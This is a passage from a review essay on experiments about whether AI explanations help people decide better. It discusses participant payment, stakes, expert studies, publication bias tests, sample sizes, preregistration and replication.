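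Participants don't always know the real terms either. In one study, researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the most thorough half of participants, then paid it to everyone. This is fair to participants and doesn't weaken the incentive if they believe the promise. But only five papers discuss how researchers explained payment to participants, so readers usually can't tell whether participants understood what would earn them more.

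### When it pays to read an explanation

Suppose a crowdworker judges 30 cases for a flat fee of $4, and each explanation takes five seconds to read. Reading them all takes two and a half minutes, in which the worker could earn 50 cents on other tasks that pay $12 an hour. The fee is the same whether or not the worker reads the explanations.

With a bonus for each correct answer, reading pays if

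h × B > t × w

where h is how much reading raises the chance of a correct answer, B is the bonus, t is the reading time and w is the value of the worker's time. Five seconds at $12 an hour cost about 1.7 cents, so the smallest worthwhile bonus depends on how much the explanation helps:

| Gain in accuracy from reading (percentage points) | Bonus needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.67 |
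| 5 | $0.33 |
| 10 | $0.17 |
| 20 | $0.08 |

With a 5-cent bonus, an explanation would have to raise accuracy by 33 percentage points to be worth reading, compared with about 3 points for a 50-cent bonus.

A large bonus for passing a threshold can be an even weaker incentive. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who follows it blindly on 30 cases has about a 97% chance of earning the $5 bonus for getting more than 65% right. Reading the explanations could therefore add at most 13 cents to their expected earnings, but would take 50 cents' worth of time. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem on their product-review tasks by setting the thresholds above the AI's accuracy.

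People also read explanations out of curiosity or because they want to do well, so a flat fee doesn't mean nobody reads them. But a flat fee does make a null result harder to interpret. If an explanation raises accuracy by 4 points for those who read it, and only a quarter of participants do, the average gain will be 1 point, about the same as Haag's pooled estimate. The average would be the same if everyone read the explanation and it raised their accuracy by only 1 point.

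A hospital might need to know which of these is true, since it could train doctors to read a useful explanation. But it shouldn't assume that they would read it without training. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool worked. Crowdworkers who skim explanations may be fairly realistic stand-ins for staff under that kind of pressure.

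### Experiments that varied the stakes

At least one experiment randomised both explanations and payment. In their fourth maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 people hard mazes and an AI's suggested exit for each. Half also saw an explanation, which was the AI's route drawn on the maze. Each person earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. If the AI is wrong one time in five, someone who values their time at $12 an hour would find it worth spending up to 30 seconds checking each answer for the higher bonus, but less than one second for the lower.

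Both the higher bonus and the drawn routes reduced overreliance. If the published estimates are log-odds, as seems likely, the higher bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 2.5, and the drawn routes cut them by a factor of about 12. The explanation therefore seems to have reduced overreliance more than a fiftyfold increase in the bonus did.

However, the researchers analysed the two effects separately and did not report whether explanations helped more when the bonus was higher, so we can't judge from this experiment whether low pay hides the value of explanations in other studies. Each person also saw only about two wrong suggestions at each bonus level, so the experiment could easily have missed an interaction between pay and explanations.

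Two other studies varied the stakes without testing explanations, and their results conflict. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying people for accuracy made them rely less on AI advice and answer more accurately. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes increased overreliance and did not improve accuracy.

Johnson had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. The low-stakes group believed that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group believed that the disease was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, which would start to shrink below 90% and reach zero at 75%. Someone who always followed the AI would have earned about £1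 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group. The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions with AI advice, but accepted more of its wrong answers.

The results may have differed because a maze route is easy to check, whereas Johnson's participants may not have known how to confirm a diagnosis. If they didn't, extra effort would not have revealed the error, and worried participants may have deferred to the AI. But the experiment was small, and participants in the higher-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake, since both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5.

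The decisions in these experiments affected only the participants, who could lose at most a few pounds or dollars. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how a doctor would use an explanation when a patient's life depends on the diagnosis.

### Experts on their own kind of task

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested experts on tasks close to their daily work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. In each experiment, a random half of the participants saw an AI's score from 0 to 100, and the rest saw the score and a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

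| | Workers, AI-only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, AI-only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found (%) | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Correct advice followed (%) | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong advice overruled (%) | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

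Only 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, but balanced accuracy gives them the same total weight as the images without one. It rose by 7.7 points for workers (p = 0.001) and 4.7 points for radiologists (p = 0.01). These gains are about 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations, far above Haag's average of 0.09. The radiologists' whole gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 32% to 23% of healthy X-rays.

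Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains to experts following more correct advice and overruling more wrong advice. Only the factory workers overruled more wrong advice, and this contributed little to their gain. Judging by the published accuracy figures, the AI made about five errors in the 200 factory images. Heatmaps helped each worker classify about ten more images correctly, but only half an image of that gain came from overruling more of the AI's errors. With heatmaps, radiologists classified about four more X-rays correctly but overruled slightly less of the wrong advice.

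Telling participants how accurate the AI was might have achieved part of this gain. The researchers told them that it could make mistakes, but not how often. Radiologists without heatmaps rejected more than a quarter of the AI's correct advice, and they might have rejected less if they had known that the AI was right about 90% of the time. An experiment could test this by adding a third group that receives the AI's accuracy but no heatmap.

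Participants' expertise doesn't seem to explain the large effect. When the researchers repeated the factory task with crowdworkers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the factory workers. The heatmaps more likely helped so much because they were quick to check. Workers saw a picture of a faultless product beside each image, so they could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the faultless product. This fits Müller's conclusion that maps help when the hard part is knowing where to look.

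Payment doesn't explain the benefit either, because the factory workers received only their normal salary and the radiologists a fee that didn't depend on performance. Explanations can evidently help people who aren't offered a bonus, at least when using them takes almost no extra time. But the experiments were realistic mainly in their tasks and participants, since wrong answers didn't send faulty circuit boards to customers or leave patients untreated.

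In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on diagnosing hospital patients, explanations helped professionals less, adding 1.5 points to accuracy. Senoner and colleagues, who cite the experiment, suggest that the gain was smaller because participants also saw deliberately biased AI systems, which could have reduced their trust.

The choice of cases can also make an expert study less realistic. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an online fraud-prevention system in which analysts review only the payments that the model is unsure about. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) tested the same analysts again in a setting closer to their normal work, still using only payments with scores in the range they review. If a model is right about 98% of all payments but only 70% of the uncertain ones, an experiment that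 samples from all payments will make it look much more reliable than it is on the cases people handle. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept the model's output could then improve their decisions in the experiment but worsen them at work.

A field experiment at a fashion company came closer to real stakes, because employees were deciding how much stock to send to each shop. They used either an interpretable algorithm or one they could not interpret, and the two performed about equally well. According to MIT Sloan, employees often overruled the interpretable algorithm because they believed they understood how it worked. Shops then ran out of stock more often and sold less. In interviews, employees described stories they had made up to connect the algorithm's inputs with its recommendations.

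This shows that understanding an algorithm can make experienced staff overconfident in their own judgement, whereas the usual worry is that explanations make people too accepting of an algorithm's advice. But the company compared two different algorithms, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect of explanations. To measure that, the company could give all employees the same recommendations, show the reasons to a random half, and compare the shops' sales.

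## Publication bias, sample size and reproducibility

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish statistically significant or welcome results more often than others. It makes the average of published results misleading, even when the experiments are well designed. Suppose 40 teams each test an explanation that has no effect. By chance, about one will find a significant benefit. If only that team publishes, readers will see one success and no failures.

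### Looking for missing results

Researchers usually look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each result as a dot. The horizontal axis is the effect size and the vertical axis is the standard error, with the most precise results at the top. If explanations always had a true effect of 0.09, 95% of experiments with 50 people per group would find effects between about −0.30 and 0.48. With 800 people per group, the range would narrow to about −0.01 to 0.19, so the dots would form an upside-down funnel. If researchers don't publish small experiments with disappointing results, the lower left of the funnel will be emptier than the lower right.

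Egger's regression tests for this asymmetry by fitting a line through the dots, with more weight on the precise results:

g = a + b × SE

If b is positive, less precise experiments tend to find larger effects. The constant a is the effect that the line predicts for a perfectly precise experiment.

The hypothetical studies A, B and C, used earlier to illustrate pooling, have effects of 0.17, 0.50 and −0.10 and standard errors of 0.14, 0.20 and 0.10, which give b = 6.1 and a = −0.70. Taken literally, this value of a would mean that explanations do serious harm, although even the largest study found an effect of only −0.10. Three studies are far too few for this method, but the example shows how an adjustment for bias can go too far. Vaccaro and colleagues cited this risk as one reason for not adjusting their 2024 results.

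Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme small studies on one side until the rest look symmetrical, then restores them and adds an invented mirror image of each. If it removed study B, the fixed-effect average would fall from 0.06 to −0.01. It would then restore B and add an invented study at −0.52, as far below the new average as B is above it.

### Why differences between studies weaken these methods

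All three methods assume that small and large experiments would find the same average effect if researchers published everything. That may be false. If small experiments tend to test carefully designed displays on doctors, and large ones test standard explanations on crowdworkers, their true effects may differ, which would make the funnel plot lopsided even without publication bias.

High heterogeneity can also hide real bias. In Haag's comparison with AI-only support, the true effects probably have a standard deviation of about 0.22. The funnel plot would therefore stay wide at the top even with very large experiments, and a gap at the bottom is hard to see.

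Egger's regression also needs experiments of different sizes. If every experiment had 100 participants and journals rejected half of the disappointing ones, the average effect would be too high, but the regression couldn't detect this. Dividing a shared control group, as Haag did, is also a problem because it makes comparisons from a large experiment with several explanations look like small experiments.

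### What the tests found

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Egger's b (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag, 2026 | Explained minus AI-only support | 0.27 (−0.54 to 1.07) | 0.52 |
| Haag, 2026 | Explained support minus unaided | 0.72 (−2.44 to 3.87) | 0.66 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Augmentation | 1.96 (0.76 to 3.16) | 0.002 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Synergy | −0.67 (−2.39 to 1.04) | 0.44 |
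| *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 | Augmentation | Not given | < 0.001 |
| *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 | Synergy | Not given | 0.098 |

Tests by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest publication bias for augmentation but not for synergy, their main outcome, although they write in their 2024 discussion that they found no evidence of bias. If their regression used standard errors, as it did in *AutoAnalysis*, an experiment with a standard error of 0.3 would on average find about 0.4 more augmentation than one with a standard error of 0.1. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers and journals care more about whether AI helps people than about whether the combination beats the AI alone.

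The asymmetry could also have causes other than publication bias. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, and experiments with crowdworkers are presumably larger. The formula for the variance of g also includes g, so very large effects automatically look less precise. With 25 people per group, an effect of 2 has a standard error of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for an effect of zero. This matters for augmentation, where some effects are that large, but hardly at all for the added effect of explanations.

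In *AutoAnalysis*, Egger's regression found clear funnel-plot asymmetry for augmentation, but trim-and-fill added no studies for either outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves open whether there is publication bias. Neither method is very reliable here because heterogeneity was high, with an I² of about 93% for both outcomes.

Haag found no significant asymmetry, but the tests are too imprecise to support Haag's conclusion that selective publication is unlikely to have biased the results. The interval for the comparison with unaided people includes the 1.96 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for augmentation. In the comparison with AI-only support, a typical standard error is about 0.2, so a b of 0.27 would mean that a typical result is about 0.05 too high, which is more than half of the average effect of 0.09. At the upper limit of the interval, it would be about 0.2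 too high, more than twice the average effect. The same regression on the 11 comparisons that Schemmer and colleagues pooled gives a b of about 1.0, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.4, which is also too wide to show whether selective publication biased the results.

### Gains from AI and gains from explanations

The clear evidence of asymmetry concerns the benefit of having AI support at all, which doesn't show that researchers also leave experiments unpublished when explanations added nothing. A team whose participants did much better with AI advice can publish that result whether or not the explanations helped. Some researchers also consider a failure of explanations worth reporting. The title of Carton and colleagues' paper on toxic comments, for example, states that explanations didn't help.

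Still, a preference for publishing gains from AI could distort the estimated effect of explanations. If a team publishes because people given AI with explanations did significantly better than unaided people, chance probably helped the group with explanations, which will also make it look too good compared with people given AI without explanations. If the team publishes because people given AI without explanations did well, explanations will look less helpful than they are. Researchers who propose a new explanation method have a more direct reason to withhold a failed test of it.

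A rough calculation suggests that selective publication alone could produce Haag's result. Suppose explanations had no effect on average, but true effects varied across experiments with a standard deviation of 0.22, and each experiment had 57 people per group. If researchers published every significant benefit and only about a third of their other results, the published average would be about 0.09. Nobody has shown that selection in this field is that strong, but funnel plots can't rule it out. Berger and colleagues allowed for publication bias in their analysis of synergy, but there seems to be no similar analysis of what explanations add to AI advice.

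### How many people an experiment needs

The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g² = 15.7 / g²

Here 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people:

| True effect (g) | Gain in accuracy if the standard deviation is 10 points | People per group |
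|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 points | 6,280 |
| 0.09 (Haag's average) | 0.9 points | 1,940 |
| 0.16 (top of Haag's interval) | 1.6 points | 610 |
| 0.20 | 2 points | 390 |
| 0.50 | 5 points | 63 |

The experiments in the meta-analyses are much smaller than this. Haag's 7,706 participants are spread over 68 comparisons, an average of about 113 people each. In Schemmer and colleagues' data, the comparisons of AI support with and without explanations ranged from 18 to 312 people.

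Even the pooled data have been barely enough to detect an effect. In the 2024 version of the meta-analysis, Haag found an average effect of 0.09 with a p-value of 0.074 and concluded that explanations had no detectable effect. Two years later, the average was the same but the p-value was 0.02, and Haag concluded that explanations led to a small improvement.

Researchers rarely explain how they chose their sample sizes. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies (88%) reported no power analysis, the kind of calculation shown above. None of the 27 qualitative studies justified its sample size either. According to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), the review covered 220 studies in all, and most of them generalised beyond the people they had tested. One concluded that "people"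 prefer a certain kind of explanation.

Without a power analysis, readers can't tell whether a null result means that the explanation failed or that the experiment was too small to detect a benefit. Some studies don't need one, such as a pilot run only to check whether participants understand the instructions.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Small experiments miss most real effects and exaggerate those they detect. With 57 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.37 standard deviations to be significant, four times Haag's average of 0.09. If the true effect were always 0.09, only about 7% of such experiments would find a significant benefit, and their estimates would average about 0.45, five times the true effect. About one in ten significant results would point in the wrong direction.

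Some of that excess may be real, because explanations probably work better in some settings than in others. If true effects vary around 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.22, the best guess for the true effect behind a result of 0.45 is about 0.30. A replication would still probably find a smaller effect than the original experiment did.

The problem is worse in very small experiments. With 15 people per group, as in the insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, a difference must reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

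Exaggerated results can also mislead researchers who do plan their sample size. A team that trusted a published effect of 0.45 would recruit about 78 people per group, but would need 1,940 per group if the true effect were 0.09.

### An experiment with 4,302 people

One experiment with far more participants than usual provides a partial check on these averages. It was published after the newest papers in Haag's sample, so it is separate evidence. For *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,302 crowdworkers in spring 2019. Each read one sentence from a radiology report and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. The researchers compared the answers with expert labels.

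Of the participants, 882 worked unaided, 1,740 saw an AI's prediction and 1,680 also saw which words it was based on. For example, when a sentence described the ear canal as "clear" and the eardrum as "normal", these participants read that the AI associated those two words with a normal diagnosis. Half of the predictions were meant to come from a model with 89% accuracy and half from one with 70%.

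Genc and colleagues had at least three people judge each sentence in each condition and analysed the majority vote. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct vote by about 1.5 (1.04 to 2.3). They don't report each group's overall accuracy, but their published statistics imply that about 86% of votes were correct. The gain was therefore roughly 4 percentage points, with an interval from almost zero to about 8.

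A gain in the accuracy of a majority vote isn't directly comparable to a gain for one person. If an explanation raises individual accuracy from 60% to 65%, the accuracy of a three-person majority rises by 7 points, from 65% to 72%. If it raises individual accuracy from 90% to 95%, the majority's accuracy rises by only 2 points.

The experiment had 4,302 participants, but each gave only one answer, so the margin of error can still be wide. If people are right about 80% of the time, comparing these two groups is about as precise as comparing two groups of just over 100 people who each judge 30 cases, assuming their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

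Recruitment is another weakness. The researchers describe the assignment as random, but they released the tasks in batches, one after another, each with only one condition. If different kinds of workers signed up on different days, the groups may have differed for reasons other than the explanations.

For sentences that most people got wrong without help, explanations raised the share of correct votes from 76% to 89% when the AI was right, and from 25% to 50% when the AI was also wrong. Genc and colleagues suggest that some explanations exposed the AI's poor reasoning by citing irrelevant words such as "left" or "canal". If so, explanations reduced overreliance in these cases. But the two results together come from only 184 votes, and their effect sizes appear to be swapped in the paper's summary.

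The paper is also inconsistent about when explanations help. According to the abstract, they work better when the AI is confident, but in the regression table the effect is large and significant when the AI's confidence is low (0.69 in log-odds) and close to zero when it is high (0.05). Either the column labels or the conclusion must be wrong. In any case, the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance (p of about 0.12).

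The experiment is evidence that explanations help on this task, but it can't show whether they help by more than the average of about one percentage point that Haag found.

### Preregistration

Researchers preregister an experiment by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the best. It also creates a public record of experiments that never appear in a journal, so reviewers can look for missing results instead of inferring them from a funnel plot.

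Senoner and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments, one on circuit boards and one on chest X-rays. They predicted that heatmaps would improve both balanced accuracy and the share of defects or lesions found, compared with the AI's advice alone. For radiologists, balanced accuracy improved, but the share of lesions found stayed at 90.4%. Because the researchers had named both measures beforehand, readers can see that only half of the prediction held for radiologists.

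No one seems to have published an estimate of how many explanation experiments are preregistered. However, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded whether each of the 106 experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis was preregistered, and their data are public, so others could calculate the rate for that sample.

### Shared data and missing statistics

Openness also varies among the meta-analyses. Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their 2024 meta-analysis and shared the data and code. They also preregistered *AutoAnalysis* and put its data on a public website. Haag offers the dataset on request. Schemmer and colleagues printed the mean, standard deviation and group size for every comparison, so readers can redo the calculation and notice figures that conflict with the original papers.

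Many of the original papers don't report this much, and Haag had to exclude eight for this reason. If all eight had compared AI support with and without explanations and found no difference, and every paper had equal weight, the average effect would fall from 0.09 to about 0.07. The missing papers might also have found benefits, but researchers often give fewer details about results that weren't significant.

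When authors didn't reply to requests for exact figures, Vaccaro and colleagues sometimes used software to measure the values from graphs. Leaving out all the effect sizes they had estimated changed average synergy only from −0.23 to −0.21 and left average augmentation at 0.64. Measuring a graph therefore seems better than discarding a paper, at least when the graph shows everything needed.

Better reporting would make both unnecessary. Rong and colleagues recommend that papers state the size of each group, exactly what each group saw, how the researchers recruited and paid participants, and which statistical test they used. They also ask for descriptive statistics. A mean and standard deviation for each group would fit in one small table.

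### Replication

Several teams have repeated their own experiments. Buçinca and colleagues ran their meal experiments twice, Ahn and colleagues used two crowdwork platforms, and Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowdworkers. These repetitions make a chance result less likely, but they can't reveal a problem built into a team's materials or methods. Replications by other teams seem rare.

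Different teams sometimes use the same task, but they usually change the explanation too. In Schemmer and colleagues' data, for example, rules raised accuracy on the income task in one experiment, while feature attributions lowered it in another. The second experiment had only nine people per group, so the results could differ because of the explanations or by chance.

A replication also needs to be much larger than a typical original experiment. If the true effect is 0.09, a replication with 57 people per group has about a 7% chance of finding a significant benefit, so failing to find one would be very weak evidence against the original result. Few teams can recruit the roughly 3,900 people needed for an 80% chance, but ten teams could each run the same experiment with 390 people and pool the data. They could also agree in advance to publish the result whatever it was.
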